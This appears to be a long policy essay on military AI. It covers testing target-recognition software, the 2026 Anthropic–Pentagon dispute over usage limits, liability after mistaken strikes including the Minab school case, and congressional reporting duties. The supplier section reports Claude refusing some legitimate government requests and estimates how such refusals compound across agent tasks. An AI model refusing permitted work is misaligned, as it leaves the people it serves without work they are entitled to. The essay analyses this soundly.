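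The most useful test for each new use may be quite cheap. When the truck program moves to the new region, analysts could check its first 100 alerts against better evidence before anyone acts on them. The program would produce that many after examining about 1,800 vehicles. If nine were right, the true share of correct alerts would probably be between 5% and 16%, which is precise enough to show that nobody should treat an alert as grounds for a strike.

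Measuring how many targets the program misses takes longer, because analysts would have to examine about 10,000 vehicles to find 50 real targets. They could instead drive 50 of their own trucks through the area, although an enemy would hide its trucks better.

The main objection is that such controls would have stopped Maven from becoming useful. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the system succeeded because it had "very little structure" and probably would not have grown as it did if it had become a program of record earlier. The overnight retraining for Ukraine supports her view. A rule that required months of review for each new theatre would have left the staff with algorithms that worked badly in snow. But her argument is strongest for experiments and exercises, where a false detection wastes a few minutes. It gives less reason to skip checking 100 alerts before the first real strike,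 since a command could finish that check in days or even hours.

A command can also build the limit into the software. Probasco describes how Maven already restricts data and adjusts its screens according to each user's role and clearance. Engineers could use the same feature to keep detections from one region off the strike-planning screen until an officer has recorded a successful check in that region. This would block an automatic connection like the navy's, but an analyst could still read a ship's name off one screen and phone it to the missile battery.

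## What the supplier can forbid, change or withhold

A command can restrict how its own staff use a system, and the company that made the underlying model can also set limits by forbidding uses in the contract, training the model to refuse them, or deciding when to replace the model. The company also knows things from its own tests that the buyer may not. Its limits might keep a general-purpose model away from work it does badly, or they might stop the model from carrying out a commander's lawful order. The Department of Defense and Anthropic spent most of 2026 fighting over which of these risks matters more.

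### What the supplier can still do after delivery

A model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds. When customers reach a commercial model over the internet, the supplier controls the copy they use, so it can screen requests, switch to a newer version or cut a customer off. The supplier loses most of these powers when it gives someone else a copy of the weights to run.

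The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the control a supplier keeps. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled on part of the dispute between Anthropic and the government. The order covers Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. Most of the technical evidence came from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it.

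| Lever | On the supplier's own service | Claude Gov on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier can suspend a customer who breaks them | They still apply, but Anthropic cannot see a breach or technically prevent one |
| Trained refusals | Present | Present, because they are part of the weights |
| Live screening | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
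| New versions | The supplier decides when to switch | The department and cloud companies test each new model before approving it |
| Shutdown | The supplier can end access | Anthropic cannot shut the model down |
| Knowledge from the supplier's own tests | The supplier decides what to share | The same |

Lin describes a delivered model as static because it cannot change by itself. That is true of the weights but not of an agent's stored memory.

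Trained refusals are the supplier's strongest remaining means of control. The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in the dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), explains that Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles that the company calls a constitution. Principles this general can produce refusals that nobody planned. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record also describes refusals that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

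An unwanted refusal is a kind of unanticipated behaviour, and even a low rate can matter. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, independently each time, an agent that makes 50 requests to finish a task has about a 5% chance of being refused at least once. As with the base-defence gun, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a refusal to be fairly sure that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

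Anthropic knows how Claude behaves in its own tests and for its commercial customers, but it cannot see the department's prompts. The department knows what its staff ask Claude for, but it may never have run the tests whose results worried the company.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. The terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these prohibitions at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth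 up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

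Two episodes made officials doubt that they could count on Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Then an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Michael cited nothing Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it.

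On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that he had three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

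Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two procurement laws. The government had never before applied this designation to a domestic company, according to an earlier ruling by the Northern District of California (2026). The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The war on Iran had begun by then, and in April Maven's users could still query the system through Claude. The department was therefore using a model in wartime that it had formally declared a danger to national security. Anthropic stressed this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could reasonably answer that removing a tool suddenly during a war might be riskier than keeping it for a few more months. But the long phase-out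 makes it harder to see why the matter was too urgent to first give Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that the law normally requires.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend one of them while it considered the case. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

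Lin ruled on the other designation on 27 August. The law behind it covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The department had first claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. By August the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door into delivered models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. She made clear that the department was free to choose another supplier.

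The D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation even when the company acts "with noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his central point, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Katsas also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

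The judges disagreed less about the technology than these results suggest. The government no longer told either court that Anthropic could access a delivered copy. Katsas was concerned about what the company might train into the next version, while Lin pointed out that the department tests each version before use. Lin's point is a good one, but tests of any practical length could miss a refusal that was rare or that a supplier had deliberately hidden. The same is true of other suppliers' models. Anthropic differed from those suppliers in having openly refused to permit two uses.

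It is also uncertain how much the department would have gained if Anthropic had signed. Lin found that the limits in the department's usage policy were purely contractual, but Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, contends that the company would have had to create new models willing to do both kinds of work. If Özden is right, the model might still not have done what the department asked after the two clauses were deleted. The department could have tested its copy on such tasks, which would at least have shown whether the model routinely refused them.

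According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court accepted that a "clean break" was reasonable because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain. That description is fair, but the review would also have shown the department where its operations depended on a language model and what would happen if the model refused or made a mistake. The department needs to know this about Claude's replacements too.

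In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had meant to stop hostile and deceptive acts, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. The National Law Review gives examples of how far the ruling could reach. A company that can cut off an online service when a customer doesn't pay can "deny" its use, and one that sends software updates can "manipulate" it.

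On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until the full court takes the case, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

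### The terms for everyone else

On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". In February, he told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his company lost the department's business, so the memo is poor evidence of how well the safety layer works. If the layer can block requests, it may also fall within Katsas's reading of "manipulate", even though the department agreed to it. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

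The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 turned the department's position into policy for national security agencies generally. Agencies are to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly restrict the use of their products. Suppliers may not disable a system without the government's approval.

The second rule protects units that depend on a system, but it could also keep a faulty one running. Suppose that on a Saturday night a supplier discovers that its model, running on a government cloud, sometimes swaps the digits in map coordinates. On its commercial service it would withdraw the model at once. Under the memorandum it must first reach an official with the authority to agree. The first rule is harder to apply, because a model's refusals can be accidental. If a supplier keeps releasing models that refuse to read intelligence about violence, an agency could mistake the results of clumsy training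 for a pattern of restriction.

### Should the maker have a veto?

The department has a strong argument about accountability. Commanders answer to elected leaders and to the law, and Anthropic's executives do not. A company that grants exceptions by telephone takes part in military decisions without being responsible for the result. Written limits only partly avoid this problem, because somebody has to interpret them. Anthropic's staff might think a gun that automatically fires at drones is not "lethal autonomous warfare", until someone points out that it could also hit a crewed helicopter. The gun's crew cannot wait for the company's lawyers to settle the question. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects when a company supplies something essential and keeps control over its lawful uses.

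Anthropic's best argument is that the model may handle some lawful uses badly. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from knowing the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran operations. Makers of military equipment routinely state limits, such as an engine's maximum temperature, without being accused of taking command. But a pilot in trouble can usually exceed that temperature and accept the damage, whereas a user has no such choice when a model refuses a task.

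That difference is a reason to treat the two limits separately. The limit on autonomous weapons rests largely on a factual claim, which Anthropic could support with test results and the department could check with its own trials. Until those trials showed otherwise, an official would have good reason to keep Claude out of such weapons, even if the contract allowed it. The limit on surveillance rests partly on a similar claim, since Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but mostly on a judgment about what a government should do to its citizens. Anthropic has no special expertise on that question, which belongs to Congress.

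A warning is also easier to ignore than a prohibition, and it could easily get lost when a contractor builds the model into another system. Under a prohibition, someone has to ask permission before the new use begins. The department could get the same benefit without giving the supplier a veto if its own rules required a named official to answer the supplier's warning in writing.

### When the maker learns something new

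Suppose a navy uses a model to summarise fuel reports. The supplier later gives the same model better tools in its own laboratory and finds that the model can break into computer networks, which at first only the supplier knows.

Unless the contract requires it, the supplier may have no clear duty to tell the navy about a new ability. American car makers must notify the safety regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The fuel model has no such defect, because it does everything the navy ordered and can also do something else. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. If the bill covers only incidents, it would not apply to an ability that has not yet harmed anyone.

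Suppliers sometimes share this kind of information. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually skilled at cyber attack, before letting anyone outside the company use it. But the briefing was voluntary, and it came before delivery, when a buyer can still decline the product.

A contract could require the supplier to tell the navy about any finding that might have changed the tests or limits behind the approval, but not about every improved benchmark score. The supplier would also explain how to reproduce the result, because Claude Gov and the commercial Claude are different models and an ability in one may be weaker in the other. The report would go to an official who could cut the model's network access that day. The navy would have to report to the supplier too, since a supplier that cannot see any prompts would not otherwise learn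 what the model does at sea.

Suppliers have some reason not to give warnings. A warning could cost them sales, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling they may fear that officials will treat it as the first step towards a restriction. The department could reduce that fear by promising never to count a warning towards the "repeated pattern" for which NSPM-11 ends contracts.

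## Who answers when an unforeseen act causes harm

American law protects military suppliers well, so even one that kept quiet about a dangerous ability may not have to pay for the harm that followed. Most other ways of holding someone liable work poorly when nobody intended the death. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether this is a fault in the law or whether nobody is to blame for what some machines do.

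### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 paper about machines that keep learning while people use them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she controls it, which means knowing enough about how it will behave and being able to act on that knowledge.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The maker fixes its behaviour and the user can predict it from the manual, so the maker answers for a bad design and the user for misuse.
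3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, and neither the maker nor the user can predict the result.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots* applied the idea to weapons. He added a premise from the ethics of war, that killing is permissible only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He then argued that no one can be when an autonomous weapon kills. Programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, because the buyer accepted that risk. The commander did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame him. Punishing the machine is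 pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control everything they do but are too young to be blamed.

Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than any in service today. The third step of Matthias's argument also applies to few current weapons, because armed forces normally freeze approved software. It applies better to an agent with a growing memory. Frozen software can still behave unexpectedly if nobody tested it properly, but somebody decided how much testing to do, so the ignorance that is supposed to excuse people may be their own fault.

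A common answer is that commanders are responsible for choosing to use a system they cannot predict. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he could not have said which child it would bite. This argument works well when the kind of harm is known. The testers of the base-defence gun could not rule out a failure rate of 1%, so a commander who switched it on with helicopters nearby has to justify that risk. The argument is weaker when nobody had thought of that kind of harm. The imagined navy's commander knew only that his ship-spotting drone ran on trained software, which sometimes behaves oddly, but that is equally true of the many systems that never hurt anyone. It would be fairer to blame him for skipping a precaution that would have exposed the problem.

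Another reply is that institutions can be responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in 2011 that an organisation with settled procedures for forming judgments and acting on them can itself be held to account. A defence ministry decides how much testing to pay for, and its files may contain facts that no single official has put together. It can also compensate victims and change its procedures. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer. Taxpayers would also fund the compensation, and the ministry would usually investigate itself.

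Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Navies do something similar when they remove a captain whose ship ran aground while he was asleep. An officer who had to accept this responsibility would have a strong reason to ask difficult questions first. But accepting it would not make the officer guilty of a crime, since a prosecutor would still have to prove what the officer did and knew.

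These replies succeed for some kinds of responsibility, because the duty to explain what happened and the duty to pay can always fall on someone. The gap remains for punishment when everyone took reasonable care, but it is doubtful that anyone deserves punishment then. A more common difficulty is what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Dozens of officials each contribute a little to a bad result, and no one's share looks large enough to justify a serious penalty.

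### Blame and the nearest operator

When many people contribute to an accident, the last one to touch the controls is the easiest to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents with automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She found that blame tended to fall on the operators, even where designers and managers had limited what they could know or do. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

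A later American case fits the pattern. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, since prosecutors accused her of streaming a television show at the time.

Elish chose revealing cases, so her work shows that operators tend to get the blame but not how often. Armed forces sometimes clear the operators instead, as US Central Command did with the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

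### One strike and four legal routes

An imagined case shows what each legal route requires. Engineers built the truck-recognition program from the earlier example to help analysts watch drone video. A colonel has it connected to the strike-planning screen in the new region, where only about one alert in eleven is right. Nobody repeats the tests, so his staff still believe the program is 95% accurate. At dusk it flags a covered truck. A lieutenant watches the video for a minute, sees nothing to contradict the alert and approves a strike. The truck was taking fruit pickers home, and the strike kills nine of them.

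**The operator.** Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. The lieutenant believed he was attacking a military lorry, so the charge fails. Some courts accept recklessness, meaning that the attacker knew of a serious risk to civilians and went ahead anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003, in the case of the general Stanislav Galić. Judges at the International Criminal Court read the Rome Statute more strictly in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. The lieutenant would be acquitted under either standard because he did not know of the risk.

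He could still be punished under his own country's military law. An American officer can be charged with dereliction of duty for mere negligence, though negligence would be hard to prove if he acted as he was trained to. The usual result is discipline without a trial. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none.

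**The commander.** Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for his forces' crimes if

- the forces were under his effective command and control;
- he knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or were about to;
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, or to report them for investigation;
- the crimes resulted from his failure to exercise proper control.

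The doctrine suits a commander who hears that his soldiers are beating prisoners and does nothing to stop them. It fits the colonel poorly, because the lieutenant committed no crime that the colonel could have prevented. Treating the program as the subordinate does not help, since software has no intent and cannot commit a crime either. A prosecutor could instead charge the colonel for his own order to connect the program, but would have to prove the colonel's intent or recklessness.

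Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is slightly more useful. Article 87 obliges states to make their commanders prevent breaches of the Conventions and the protocol, and Article 86 makes superiors liable to criminal or disciplinary penalties if they had information that should have warned them of a breach. A breach need not be a crime, so if the lieutenant failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a state that belongs to the protocol could discipline the colonel for letting it happen, provided the colonel had such information.

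Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its soldiers, even when they exceed their orders. If those acts break the laws of war, the state must pay compensation, under a rule dating from the Hague Convention of 1907. Nobody has to prove that a particular person meant harm. Liability depends on whether the forces took the precautions the law requires, including doing everything feasible to verify the target, so a reasonable mistake may not break any rule. In this case the mistake looks unreasonable, because checking the program's first 100 alerts would have taken a few days at most.

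State responsibility is the best legal fit for unforeseen behaviour but the hardest to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear only cases against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It held in 2012 that national courts must generally give a foreign state immunity for what its forces do in war. Victims' families would also struggle to sue the United States in its own courts, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

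**The maker.** The families might sue the company that made the program. They would first need to show that it was defective, and the company would answer that it sold a tool for analysts and the colonel misused it. It could then try the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if

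- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first condition is hard to apply to machine learning. If the military asked only for 95% accuracy and left the company to choose the training images, a court could find that the government never approved the feature that caused the error. The third condition stops suppliers from hiding what they know, but it covers only known dangers, so a company that never looks for unexpected abilities has nothing to disclose.

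Suppliers have had further protection in wartime. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis air-defence system, and in 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed both claims because they arose from combat.

### If somebody had reported the errors

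The case changes if a sergeant checked 40 of the program's alerts a week before the strike, found that 36 were civilian lorries, and wrote to the colonel, who read the message and changed nothing.

| Route | No earlier report | The colonel had read the report |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge against the lieutenant | Fails, because he made an honest mistake | Still fails, unless he had seen the report too |
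| Command responsibility | Fails, because no subordinate committed a crime | Still fails, unless the lieutenant also knew and his approval was therefore criminal |
| The colonel's own conduct | Perhaps dereliction, for skipping the tests | Dereliction is much easier to prove, and a war crime is arguable where recklessness is enough |
| State responsibility | Strong | Stronger, because the risk was known and a check was easy |
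| Claim against the maker | Weak | Weak, unless the maker had also learned of the errors and kept quiet |

The report therefore matters most for judging the colonel's own conduct, since he can no longer claim that the error rate surprised him. If he keeps the warning to himself, he still isn't liable under command responsibility, because that doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate and the lieutenant remains innocent.

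Liability is harder to judge when the commander never read the report. In 2001 the Yugoslavia tribunal decided, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp, that a commander is liable if he had warning information, even if he never read it, but not merely for failing to look for it. Under that test, a message in the colonel's own inbox would count, but a note in another unit's database probably would not. The judges in the Bemba case thought that "should have known" also requires commanders to look for such information. Neither court was considering software, but the difference could decide a case in which one office recorded a problem and another ordered the strike.

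### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, though the government has never publicly accepted this.

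The number of dead is uncertain. Iranian authorities first reported 168 dead, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). They counted "at least 110" children but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) put the total at 175 or more. In early April the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). A UN fact-finding mission seems to have used the same figure, since it counted at least 178 dead in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not confirmed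 any of these numbers.

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the school strike. Within days of the strike, two officials told Reuters that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Defense Secretary Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). By October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers still planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The causes were still officially unexplained on 22 November, according to an Atlantic account relayed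 by the Russian regional site 72news.ru in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). After Kunduz, by comparison, the military released a redacted report within seven months.

The best available explanation therefore comes from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that the school stood on land once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that American databases still listed it as military. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that planners used roughly seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling, since commercial images of that age did show it.

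The White House wanted an overwhelming first day, which left little time for checking targets. Hegseth had cut the military's civilian-harm prevention teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and officials could not tell whether one would have caught the error.

AI played a smaller part in this than many accounts suggest. Officials said that planners entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying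 data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target.

Küsters and Conradie go further and write that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, working inside Maven, identified the school as a target. They rely on a Substack post and a Guardian article. The officials' account doesn't support their claim, because the military listing predated Claude's arrival in Maven by years. NDTV carried a Bloomberg report that the military used Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations, but that does not show that Claude was involved in the decision about this site.

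On this evidence, staff in the Minab case relied on an ability that the system may never have had, which is closer to the opposite of an AI doing something unforeseen. It is just as much a failure to know what the system does, and it raises the same question of who should have told them.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Its report is not legally binding. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission described the United States as "acting recklessly" and aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission also reported that the Americans had unverified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, which the officials' published account does not mention. The White House and the State Department rejected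 the findings.

Recklessness would satisfy the standard in the Galić case but probably not the International Criminal Court's, and neither the United States nor Iran had joined that court when the war began. The mission also attributes awareness of the risk to a country, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was aware of it. The analyst's note does not settle this, because it was stored where the targeting staff might never have seen it. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was out of date. If that report is accurate, it would matter more than the note, because an officer who dismissed such a warning would be in much the same position as the colonel who read the sergeant's message.

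State responsibility again looks like the strongest route. Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran* concludes that American forces failed to take feasible precautions, and the satellite images support this, since commercial pictures could have prompted a second look. Iran has begun proceedings in the United States and several European countries, according to *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* in the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper with an obvious interest. If so, state immunity will probably be the first obstacle. A claim against Palantir would face the contractor defence. Palantir employs people at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so lawyers would want to know whether any of those employees had noticed what the command's staff expected of the software.

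### Remedies that do not depend on finding a culprit

Detailed logs would help with every route. For the fruit pickers' lorry, a useful log would show the program's version, the image, which evidence the lieutenant opened and how long he spent on it. It would also need to record who authorised the connection to strike planning and how many alerts the lieutenant had to handle that hour. Without those last two entries, the log would show only a junior officer approving a bad strike, and the blame would fall on him, as Elish would expect. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy. The 2019 note about Minab shows that recording a fact does little good unless the record is linked to the target it concerns.

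Naming an owner for each use of a system would partly solve the problem of many hands. The colonel would have to sign for the new use and state which tests supported it, and his signature would later be evidence of what he knew. Existing American rules are more general. The revised targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever automated tool they use. NSPM-11 promises that commanders are "personally accountable", but according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), that promise is attached to limits on censorship, bias and surveillance, which no dedicated body enforces. Neither rule identifies who answers for software that one command built, another approved and a third connected to its weapons. But a named owner who lacked the money for tests or the power to refuse would be another crumple zone, a slightly more senior officer blamed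 for harm he had little power to prevent.

Compensation without fault would help victims even when nobody can establish blame. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons whether or not anyone committed a crime. A 1972 space treaty provides a precedent by making states liable for any damage on the ground caused by satellites they launch. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canada in 1978.

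The United States has made such payments for deaths in combat, without admitting liability. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on flight 655, or about $249,000 for each victim. At that rate, payments for 156 deaths at Minab would total about $39 million before adjusting for inflation. That is less than a thousandth of the $48 billion that, according to 72news.ru, the Pentagon estimates it has spent on operations and munitions in the war. But the fund that Congress authorised in 2019 for payments to civilians harmed by American forces is limited to $3 million a year, enough for 12 victims at the same rate.

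Governments may resist paying an enemy's citizens while a war goes on, and a fixed price could tempt them to pay and stop investigating. They can avoid the second problem by letting families accept the money without having to drop other claims or end the investigation. Separating payment from blame could even make the investigation more honest, because an officer who admits a mistake would no longer expose the government to a claim it could otherwise have avoided.

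## Legislatures, auditors and treaties as checks on the military

Even an honest military investigation does the public little good if nobody outside the armed forces can read it. Legislators, auditors, judges and other governments are supposed to oversee the officials who test, approve and command military AI, but they learn most of what they know about it from the department they oversee, often only after troops have started using a system.

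### What Congress must be told

Congress added a reporting requirement on autonomous weapons in each of three consecutive annual defence acts. The Congressional Research Service lists all three, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains the newest in more detail.

| Law | When the duty applies | What the defence committees receive | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 act, section 251 | The department changes Directive 3000.09 | The change and the reasons for it, within 30 days | A change in how officials apply the same text |
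| 2025 act, section 1066 | Every year to the end of 2029 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Software that only proposes targets |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | The department waives the directive's review | An unclassified notice within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Any extension beyond that duration |

None of these duties delays a weapon. Suppose the deputy secretary waives senior review of the hypothetical tank-hunting aircraft on 1 March, and a unit starts flying it 20 times a day on 2 March. By 31 March, when the notice is due, the aircraft will have flown almost 600 patrols. If it picks the wrong vehicle on 1% of them, that is about six errors before anyone has to tell the committees that the aircraft exists.

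For large arms exports, by contrast, American law requires the president to notify Congress before the sale, usually 30 days ahead, so that members have time to object. They can stop the sale only by passing a law, which the president can veto, and Congress has never blocked a sale that way. Advance notice has still made a difference, because senior committee members have delayed sales by informally withholding their agreement, which they cannot do with a weapon that is already in use.

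Basumallik and colleagues suggest a smaller change, which is to require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration. If the department expects a waiver to last six months but keeps it for three years, section 1061 doesn't require a second notice, and the waiver might not appear in later annual reports either.

A more basic weakness is that these duties apply only when the department makes certain decisions, such as approving a weapon or waiving a review. If an approved weapon began to behave unexpectedly in service, the department could comply with all three laws without reporting it.

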